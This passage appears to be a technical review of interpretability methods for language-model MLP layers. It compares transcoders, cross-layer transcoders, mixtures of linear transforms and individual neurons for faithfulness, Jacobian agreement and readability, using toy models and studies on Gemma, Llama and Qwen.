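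The middle of the model is the hardest part to reproduce. With 10 latents per layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 was unexplained, and the shared budget reduced this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Each doubling of the number of transcoder latents lowered the average unexplained variance by about 11%, so halving it would take about 76 times as many latents if the trend continued.

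## Whether the replacement works the way the original does

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately without computing it the way the MLP does, just as different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Dunefsky and colleagues call the error term in the transcoder's training loss the "faithfulness loss", but that term compares only outputs, and the other term only rewards sparsity. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) sets a stricter standard, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the replacement to work by the same mechanism as the original.

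SAEs carry less of this risk because they describe only what a vector contains. If an SAE's latents are readable and add up to the vector, the description is sound, even though the computation may still be hard to follow. A transcoder's latents amount to a theory of how the layer computes, and if that theory is wrong, the transcoder may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

An ordinary transcoder can depart only so far from the original, because it has one nonlinear step per layer and its output has to match the real one after each layer. Two sorting programs that had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But the transcoder could still use a different mechanism within a single step.

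### A memorised data point

In Olah's toy model, the original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using the two neurons ReLU(x_i) and ReLU(−x_i) for each number. Each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The original layer has no special treatment for p. Three of its neurons are active, and each produces one of the three 1s. But the transcoder learned an extra latent whose contribution to the output has the form

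p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the latent has an activation of 1 at p, where p · x = 3, and produces the whole output by itself. It is active only when the first three inputs add up to more than 2. The transcoder has therefore memorised p, although the original layer did not.

This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active latent replaces three. The reduction occurs each time p appears, so the total grows with both the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty. When Olah varied the frequency and strength, their product determined whether memorised latents formed.

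The transcoder gets the full saving only if its three ordinary latents are also inactive at p, and their read vectors did rotate to make them inactive. Suppose the latent for x_1 becomes ReLU(x_1 − ½x_2 − ½x_3), and the other two change in the same way. The replacement still gives the right answer for (1, 0, 0). For (1, 1, 0), however, the first two latents each have activation ½ and the memorised latent is inactive, so the replacement returns (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

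Language models very likely memorise some passages, so a transcoder should have latents for them. But a latent for a common passage looks the same whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

At p, the original layer and the memorised latent give the same output but respond differently to small changes. These are their Jacobians for the first three inputs and outputs:

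| | Original: x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Memorised latent: x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y_3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the replacement, raising x_2 also raises y_1, which depends only on x_1 in the original. No other choice of λ would fix this, because a single latent can respond to changes along only one direction, while the original responds to changes along three.

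Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries. Calculating both matrices would take a great deal of computation, so the training multiplies their difference by a random vector and penalises the squared length of the result. Averaged over many random vectors, that squared length is proportional to the sum, and each step needs only the two layers' responses to one small change in their input. With this penalty, the memorised latent disappeared, although the three ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

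Comparing Jacobians has an advantage over comparing weights directly, because weights can differ when the computation is the same. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's read vector and bias while halving its write vector changes the weights but not the computation or the Jacobian.

A transcoder could still imitate the right derivatives using latents that contribute almost nothing to the output. For example, near x = 1, the latent ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 but an activation of only 0.01, so it adds very little to an L1 penalty. Olah reduced the problem with a penalty closer to a count of active latents, and suggested also penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

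Superposition is a reason not to match the Jacobian exactly. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When only this feature is active, the layer should respond strongly to changes along one direction and weakly along nine others, which reflect the neurons' other functions. A transcoder that reproduced all ten responses would be copying interference. Olah therefore recommends better but not perfect agreement. This makes the score hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of a real layer's Jacobian is interference. Olah also calls the note very preliminary, and its experiments cover only the toy layer.

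### Language models with known neurons

Checking whether a transcoder reproduces a language model's mechanism requires knowing what that mechanism is. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model for this purpose on short children's stories. It has five layers with 8,192 ReLU neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer can write to the residual stream. Its neurons are much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. They scored 86.6% on a test where guessing scores 50%, while the ordinary model's neurons scored 60.5%.

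The researchers then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, so it could have copied the layer perfectly. Its normalised error fell to 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's write vector and that of the closest latent was only 0.709. An SAE trained on the layer's output had an error of 3.8% and an average cosine similarity of 0.465. Random vectors would average about 0.23. Predicting the output from the input evidently helps recover the true units. But even with a 1% error, there was still a large gap between the write vectors, and the average doesn't show whether most neurons are slightly off or some are missing altogether.

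An MLP trained to imitate a layer may not learn the same neurons, even if it has the same architecture. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs, called students, to imitate a 10,240-neuron layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted an original neuron as recovered if the directions a single student neuron reads from and writes to both had a cosine above 0.7 with the original's. A student of the same width recovered 72.6% of the neurons and explained 97.7% of the variance. A student one eighth as wide recovered only 0.9% of the neurons but explained about 85% of the variance.

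One neuron in the original layer responds to opening brackets in asides. A student one quarter as wide had no close match for it, but the student's em-dash neuron pushed the output in the same direction. The bracket neuron was among the original layer's 32 most active neurons on 87 of the 100 tokens that most activated the em-dash neuron. The em-dash neuron and other punctuation neurons in the student together approximated the bracket neuron's effect.

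Different mechanisms may also give different outputs on altered inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed bounds on the difference between a layer and its replacement for all activations in a region around those of a given text. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial, grew in later layers, and was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. These regions probably include activations that no real sentence produces, so the gap on paraphrases may be smaller.

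### Shortcuts across layers

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because its latents can also write directly to the outputs of later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what it does with this freedom on a network whose weights they set by hand. The network has two MLP layers and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

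where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  and  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  and  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input, all in the first layer. Only eight latents were ever active. Four each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the answer directly. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal. The transcoder therefore computes the answer straight from the inputs, while the original computes it from the two XORs. Separate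 transcoders for each layer also reconstructed the layers perfectly, but they kept the intermediate step.

Some readers of the study replied that a different circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and one suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. Even that test might not reveal the difference. Consider four latents that read the inputs directly:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)  and  ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

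ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3)  and  ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Their sum equals i for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, so comparing outputs in that range could not distinguish the two circuits, but intervening between the layers could. With a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, setting e and g to 0 before the second layer changes the original's answer from 1 to 0. The latents that read the inputs directly would still give 1, so anyone who used the transcoder's circuit to predict the effect of this intervention would get it wrong.

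Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training loss, which adds little penalty when an already active latent writes to another layer. A common penalty depends on the length of all the latent's write vectors joined into one long vector. Two write vectors of length 1 in the same latent then give a penalty of 1.41, whereas two separate latents with the same activations would give 2. They suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, which would make the two penalties equal. However, a reader who had tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active latents were distributed across layers.

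The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Separate transcoders, trained together on the same data, had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but they were spread fairly evenly across layers with separate transcoders. The Gemma transcoders came from two different sources, so other differences in training could have contributed to this result.

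One example is the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped promote "sell". These latents were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent latents, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The suppression experiment is good evidence that the model uses some general information about verb forms here. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be correct here.

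Skipping layers is sometimes appropriate, since researchers designed cross-layer transcoders for features that several layers merely strengthen. The researchers propose cutting the connection between the layers to distinguish such features from real intermediate steps. The behaviour should survive the cut if the layers only strengthen a feature, and fail if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed.

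Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possibly related pattern in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that the model spreads over neurons in several layers would also not resemble any single neuron.

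### Lookup tables and linear transforms

Even a transcoder that predicts correctly can divide a simple computation into too many pieces. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues complain in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation. Their example is the lookup latents for addition, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Covering every ordered pair of last digits this way takes 100 entries.

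A model that represents numbers as angles, as Llama's addition neurons do, could add by rotation, which is much simpler than using a lookup table. On the circle with period 10, adding 9 means rotating by 324°. The digit 6 starts at 216° and ends at 540°, which is the same as 180°, the angle for 5. The same rotation works for every starting digit, so ten rotations could replace the table's 100 entries, which give correct answers but don't show the rule that connects them.

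Olah distinguishes between descriptions that are unfaithful because they give the wrong mechanism and descriptions that are unnecessarily complicated. If the model uses rotations, the lookup table has both problems.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore replace the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

ŷ = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The vector e_t and threshold b_t determine whether transform t is active and how strongly, and a sparsity penalty keeps most transforms inactive. An active transform multiplies the input x by the matrix U_t V_t, so what it writes depends on the input, whereas an active transcoder latent always writes along the same direction. In the digit example, a second number ending in 9 could activate a transform that performs the 324° rotation.

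Full-size matrices would have too many parameters, so each transform has a limited rank, which means it reads and writes along a limited number of directions. The best mixture the researchers found had N transforms of rank 512, 2N of rank 256, and so on down to 16N of rank 32. Each group has about the same total number of parameters.

The researchers compared these mixtures with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each level of compute, both methods had the same number of parameters, and the largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. Even the smallest mixtures had lower error at the same sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders also seemed to stop improving at the largest sizes, though the researchers note that poor tuning might explain this.

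"The same sparsity" means the same number of active units, which favours the mixtures. A transform of rank 32, the smallest size, has about as many parameters as 32 transcoder latents, and one of rank 512 has about as many as 512, so ten active transforms can involve thousands of directions. The result shows that the mixture is a far more efficient approximation for its total size, but not that a person would have less to understand on each token.

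The researchers also compared Jacobians, using the 18-layer model from the work on attribution graphs. At the same number of active units, the mixtures' Jacobians matched the original layer's substantially better than the transcoders' did. The match was worse for larger transcoders than for smaller ones, but more stable for the mixtures.

Part of this advantage follows from the architecture, because a transcoder responds along at most as many directions as it has active latents. If it had 50 active latents and the original layer responded equally strongly along 1,000 directions, the cosine similarity between their Jacobians could not exceed √(50/1000), or about 0.22. A mixture with 50 active transforms is not subject to this limit. But if many of the layer's weaker responses are interference, as Olah expects, some of the mixture's better agreement with the layer may come from reproducing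 interference. The mixture is probably closer to what the layer computes, although the Jacobian score doesn't measure how much closer it is to the mechanism researchers want to find.

It is also hard to say what a transform does. The conditions that activate transforms are about as easy to describe as those for transcoder latents. One high-rank transform is active on full stops, for instance, and another on Spanish text. To find out what the transforms do when active, Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and calculated how strongly each transform connects each pair of latents:

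e_target · (U_t V_t d_source)

The strongest connections were hard to interpret, presumably because they include interference weights. The researchers had more success labelling the edges of attribution graphs with the transforms that carry them. Some transforms appeared to perform recognisable operations, but many edges ran through transforms for common words such as "is". Other labels added nothing, as when a "France" transform connected a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent.

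Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar architecture, the mixture of decoders, and tested it on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. It preserved the models' performance better than transcoders at every level of sparsity, including transcoders with a linear path. Its units were about as good at detecting known concepts and steering the model's text. Its output is

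ŷ = (Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where z is the hidden layer of an ordinary MLP with as many neurons as the original, a is a sparse list that says which units are active, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sparse units therefore rescale the output of a dense MLP. If Cᵀa were always a vector of ones, the formula would reduce to that MLP, which could simply copy the original layer. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that this method has explained the layer, because the neurons in z are as hard to interpret as before.

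### Hidden mixtures of experts

Perhaps sparse replacements work because the original layer is already a collection of specialised parts. Many recent language models are explicitly designed this way, using a mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few small networks for each token. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tested whether ordinary MLP layers approximately compute such a mixture.

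The motivation is mathematical. Suppose a layer's inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. Boix-Adsera proved that a sparse mixture with fewer active neurons than half the input dimensions then cannot closely approximate even the function that returns its input unchanged, unless it has an enormous number of expert combinations. If each input instead combines a few directions from a large, nearly orthogonal dictionary, as SAEs assume, a mixture can approximate any linear function with one single-neuron expert per direction, because the router only has to select the experts for the directions present.

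Boix-Adsera trained new networks to imitate the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma-270M on about 4 million activations from Wikipedia text. Some were ordinary MLPs of various widths. The others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, and each mixture also included a small MLP that was always active and accounted for half of the active neurons. In the two larger models, some mixtures matched an ordinary MLP's accuracy with one eighth as many active neurons. As a control, Boix-Adsera replaced the real activations with normally distributed vectors of the same mean and covariance, and the mixtures' advantage almost vanished.

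The control shows that the advantage depends on the structure of real activations, but not that the layer itself has that structure. The proof for linear functions holds for any weights, so a layer with no specialised parts could pass the same test if its inputs were sparse enough. Another useful control would keep the real activations and give the layer random weights. If mixtures approximated the random layer just as efficiently, the advantage would mostly be due to the inputs.

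The mixtures also need few neurons on each token partly because they have so many in total. Pythia-410M's layer has 4,096 neurons, while the largest mixture trained to imitate it has 100,000 experts. Boix-Adsera trained these experts from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show which of the original layer's neurons, if any, work together as an expert.

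## How much can be read directly from the neurons

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a layer's own neurons are much more useful for analysis than they once seemed. Arora and colleagues traced small circuits through the neurons of unmodified models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that many of the latents a transcoder uses most often are close copies of single neurons. Researchers had turned to transcoders and similar replacements because neurons seemed too polysemantic to analyse, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives this as a reason to look beyond individual neurons.

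### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues first studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences per template to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. They tracked m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

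To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone and fixed all the others at their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that survives:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_none is the preference with every neuron fixed at its average. If the preference for "have" is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit alone, and 0 for m_none, faithfulness is 95%. The reverse experiment fixed only the circuit's neurons at their averages. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference should then disappear.

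Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions. Earlier work had used the output dimensions as the baseline for SAEs, which made neurons look worse than they are. One neuron's write vector typically changes all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit of output dimensions may need thousands of entries to capture that neuron's effect.

At first, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the circuits of SAE latents. A better way of choosing neurons closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. That is a very small share of the model's 458,752 neurons, especially since the circuits count a neuron separately at each token position. Neurons also had an advantage over output dimensions in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the search for circuits didn't use sentence pairs.

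### Freezing the nonlinearities

The most direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to change its activation and run the model again, but this takes one run per neuron. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients:

score = (a − a′) × (change in m per unit of activation)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and a′ is its activation on the other sentence in the pair. If a is 3, a′ is 1, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference, the neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

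A gradient describes only small changes, so it can be a poor guide in a deep network. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient at several points between a′ and a. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each requiring a separate backward pass through the model. They got better results from RelP, which needs only one pass. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) had compared the method's estimates with the effects of real interventions. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients.

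RelP runs the model normally but treats some quantities as constants when it calculates gradients. These include the attention weights and rescaling factors, as in attribution graphs, and also part of the neuron's nonlinearity. Swish multiplies the gate reading g by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on g, and RelP freezes that number at its current value c. The activation becomes

a = c g u

where u is the neuron's other reading.

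This is still a product, so a simple attribution would count it twice. Suppose g = 3, u = 2 and c = 0.95, so the activation is 5.7. Multiplying g by its gradient gives 3 × (0.95 × 2) = 5.7, and multiplying u by its gradient also gives 5.7, for a total of 11.4. The half rule gives each reading half of its contribution, 2.85, so the total is 5.7. Without this rule, attribution would double at each gated layer along a path, growing by a factor of 32 after five layers.

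Because of the freezing, the circuit can show that a neuron passed on a signal but not why its gate was open. But the approximation doesn't inflate the faithfulness scores, because Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on the original model with nothing frozen.

They also measured the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. A diagram with that many arrows is too large to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

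### From Dallas to Austin through neurons

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They then removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset they tried and seemed to be always active, which left 257.

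From these, they picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written in earlier work. The neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, using different units of analysis.

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes mostly made sense. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 similar questions.

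This is good evidence that a few neurons control separate steps of the calculation. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their account. Some of the other 23 also match their descriptions only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

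### What the same neurons do elsewhere

A neuron can be useful in a circuit without having the same meaning in every context. The "Dallas" neuron also responds to Houston, but this causes no confusion in a question that doesn't mention Houston. On other text, we could not infer from the neuron's activity that the model had detected Dallas.

The agreement task restricts a neuron's possible meanings even more, since all its sentences are in English and follow four templates. One of the most important neurons is number 12056 in layer 19. Its automatic description mentions the word *podem*, Portuguese for "they can", for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves and found that the negative activations occur on English plural subjects such as "they". The positive ones are less consistent, but many occur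 on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The circuit depends only on the neuron's response to English plurals.

Choosing circuits only for their size and performance can mislead in other ways too. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives evidence that, in models with mostly zero weights, a pruning method optimised for these goals produced circuits that did not reflect how the models work. Arora and colleagues' second test offers some protection because it shows that the model loses its preference without the chosen neurons, but it does not show what those neurons do on other tasks.

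*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared neurons with trained dictionaries on a broader set of tests. In one, a classifier had to detect properties such as sentiment from a few selected units. Its accuracy in a middle layer was:

| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

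Neurons did almost as well as SAE latents, but so did the neurons of an untrained model, so the test is too weak to show that either neurons or latents describe the model well. Neurons did clearly better than latents on a test of feature absorption, which checks whether a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is split over several neurons or latents. Gemma's neurons scored 0.000 and the SAE scored 0.087, where lower is better.

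### Keeping only the most active neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons directly with transcoders. They split each neuron by sign, then kept only the most active units in each layer, usually 32, 64 or 128 per token. This turns the original MLP into a narrow transcoder whose latents are the model's own neurons.

Simply discarding the other neurons worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned output's squared error was larger than the variance of the real output, so always predicting the average would have been more accurate. The researchers therefore trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output:

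ŷ = W y_pruned + b

With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, though transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output better. Adding a linear path from the layer's input narrowed the reconstruction gap but did not improve the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but has little effect on the model's behaviour.

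The comparison probably favours the neurons, though. The researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, and they describe no such adjustment for the transcoders. The correction also adds about 6.6 million unlabelled weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, so the replacement contains more than the model's own pruned neurons.

In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not. Neuron graphs can still be useful. Gemma 3 27B often produces distressed-sounding replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. From a graph of this behaviour, a language model selected 41 neurons that seemed related to distress, such as ones for apologies and guilt. Multiplying their write vectors by −4 reduced the share of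 conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks were unchanged to three decimal places.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski drew attribution graphs for the same model with neurons and with transcoders, many of the neurons and transcoder latents had similar connections, responded to similar text and promoted similar tokens. They call a latent a "neuron feature", meaning a copy of a neuron, if its encoder direction is close to the neuron's read direction and its decoder direction is close to the same neuron's write vector. Both cosines must exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

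Copies accounted for a large share of latent activations in most of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, though the exact share depends on the definition. Two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6, the share ranged from 38% to 83% and was above half in 10 of the 13. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, it ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half in only seven.

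Copies make up a much smaller share of the dictionary's latents than of its activations. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they were 8.9% of the latents but 63.8% of the activations, because they are active far more often than other latents. Their small share of the latents helps explain why *Transformer Key-Value Memories* found that most transcoder latents have no close counterpart among the neurons.

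A copy usually responds to only some of the text that activates its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median copy was active about a third as often as its neuron. Transcoders may therefore be selecting the neurons' stronger and clearer responses.

### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the latents that copy neurons are also more faithful to the MLP than the other latents. They calculated the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was about 0.3 for all active latents together, about the same for the copies alone, and about 0.05 without the copies. Nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer therefore came from the copies.

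Combining several neurons does not by itself explain the other latents' low scores. Suppose ten neurons are active with equal slopes, their read vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are their write vectors. A latent that reads and writes along the average of all ten would have a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with the layer's Jacobian, the same as a copy of one neuron. A low score therefore means that the latent's pairing of what it reads with what it writes has little counterpart in the layer's response to small changes in its input.

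In later layers, pruned neurons matched the Jacobian better, by 0.1 to 0.2, than transcoders with the same number of active units did, though some of the extra agreement may come from interference. Like any comparison of Jacobians, this one covers only small changes to the input.

### Which latents reappear

If a latent reflects something in the layer, a second transcoder trained from a different random seed should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 260,000 latents, roughly 20,400 reappeared in the other transcoder, and 12,600 of these were copies. With a million latents each, only about 22,000 reappeared. The layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron once for each sign.

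Most stable latents were copies in most of the TopK transcoders, but not in transcoders that learn an activation threshold for each latent, another common type used in Gemma Scope. For this type, at the same size of about 260,000 latents, around 67,000 reappeared but only 13,000 were copies, so at least four fifths of the recurring latents were not copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what these latents represent. They may be stable combinations of neurons, or patterns in the data that any similar training run would find.

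The number of copies also depends on how training starts. In TopK transcoders, many latents that were not copies had moved surprisingly little from their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48 between start and finish. When the encoders started near neuron directions instead, the share of latents that ended with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training evidently constrains encoder directions only loosely, so a latent's resemblance to a neuron can partly reflect its starting point.

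### Copies of the addition neurons

The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are a test case with a known mechanism. In a public transcoder of the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write strongly into the subspace holding the answer. When they subtracted the contributions of all 87 from the MLP's output, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as far as when Feucht and colleagues removed the neurons themselves.

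Of the 87 latents, 63 are close matches for addition neurons. Removing only these lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But that can't be the whole explanation, because removing them along with the close matches lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. They may matter only when the main signal is already weak.

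A second case is a word's position in a line of text, which a model needs in order to predict line breaks. Of the eight latents in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B with the clearest preference for a particular number of characters since the last break, seven closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

### Strong and weak activations

These results mostly concern neurons at their most active, and neurons are harder to read when they are less active. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by giving a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking which unit a new passage belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the example passages came from the strongest activations. When they came from the whole range of activations, its accuracy for neurons fell noticeably, to below its accuracy for latents.

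A similar pattern appears in image models. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that about 85% of 128 sampled neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study, which looked only at the highest activations, had put the share at 31%. The two studies used different procedures, so their percentages allow only a rough comparison. Even strong activations don't always correspond to a single concept, as the lists of patterns in *NeuronScope* showed.

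Activation level may help separate the patterns. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared neuron activations on different categories of text, such as articles about business and about technology. For the neurons most important to a category, the activations for different categories formed bell curves with limited overlap. For unimportant neurons, the curves overlapped heavily, so activation level was little help in identifying the category.

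The other neurons in the layer provide more information about what a neuron's activation means. For each of 50 neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski sorted the strongest activations into 16 clusters, based only on the activations of the rest of the layer at the time. A language model could tell two clusters of the same neuron apart 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still succeeded 76% of the time when its examples came from the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster. Reading a few other neurons together is therefore often enough to recover a polysemantic neuron's current meaning.

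Early layers fit the neuron view less well. In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, copies of neurons made up 13% to 25% of the nodes in the first third of the model and 56% to 60% in the last third, depending on how heavily the researchers pruned the graph. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

### Pairs of words

Transcoders have a clear advantage at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski first compared neurons with dictionaries on 113 classification tasks, using the single best unit for each task. Neurons did better on 70 to 87 of the tasks, depending on the model. Dictionaries did better on 6 to 18, but many of those involved detecting pairs of words.

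The researchers then built a larger test from 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The counterexamples included each word without the other, so detecting one word was not enough. Classifiers that used a few neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. To check whether a unit represented the pair, the researchers took the best single unit from the first six layers and looked at the passage that activated it most. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and 0.0% of the neurons.

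Both results are possible because a neuron can respond slightly more to "social security" than to the counterexamples while responding most strongly to something else. For the same reason, the neurons' better performance on the 113 tasks is weaker evidence that they represent the properties being tested, since a classifier can work well without a unit that represents the property.

The 75.6% is not typical of all transcoders. For Qwen 3 4B, the best transcoder, which had a special training objective, reached 21.7%, and an ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%. Neurons can also do better when there are more of them, which fits the theory of superposition. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture of experts with about 90,000 neurons per layer in its routed experts, the best of those neurons matched the word pair in 20.1% of cases.

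### The word "red"

Another case shows how a transcoder can separate meanings that its neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate *красное*, a Russian word for "red". No neuron in layer 22 responded only to red. Three others became active instead:

| Neuron | What activates it | Activation on the Russian word |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | Colours and the word "color" | 8.00 |
| 5039 | "Red", "transparent" and other words | 5.31 |
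| 10102 | Similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" | 1.40 |

A TopK transcoder of the same layer had two latents whose strongest activations were all on "red" and which did not closely match any one neuron. The write direction of one was roughly

0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

where each neuron stands for its write vector. The cosine similarity between this sum and the latent's direction was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense, because "red or transparent" together with "a colour" suggests red. Neurons 10100 and 4137 respond to similar-looking fragments such as "rid" and to the letter R.

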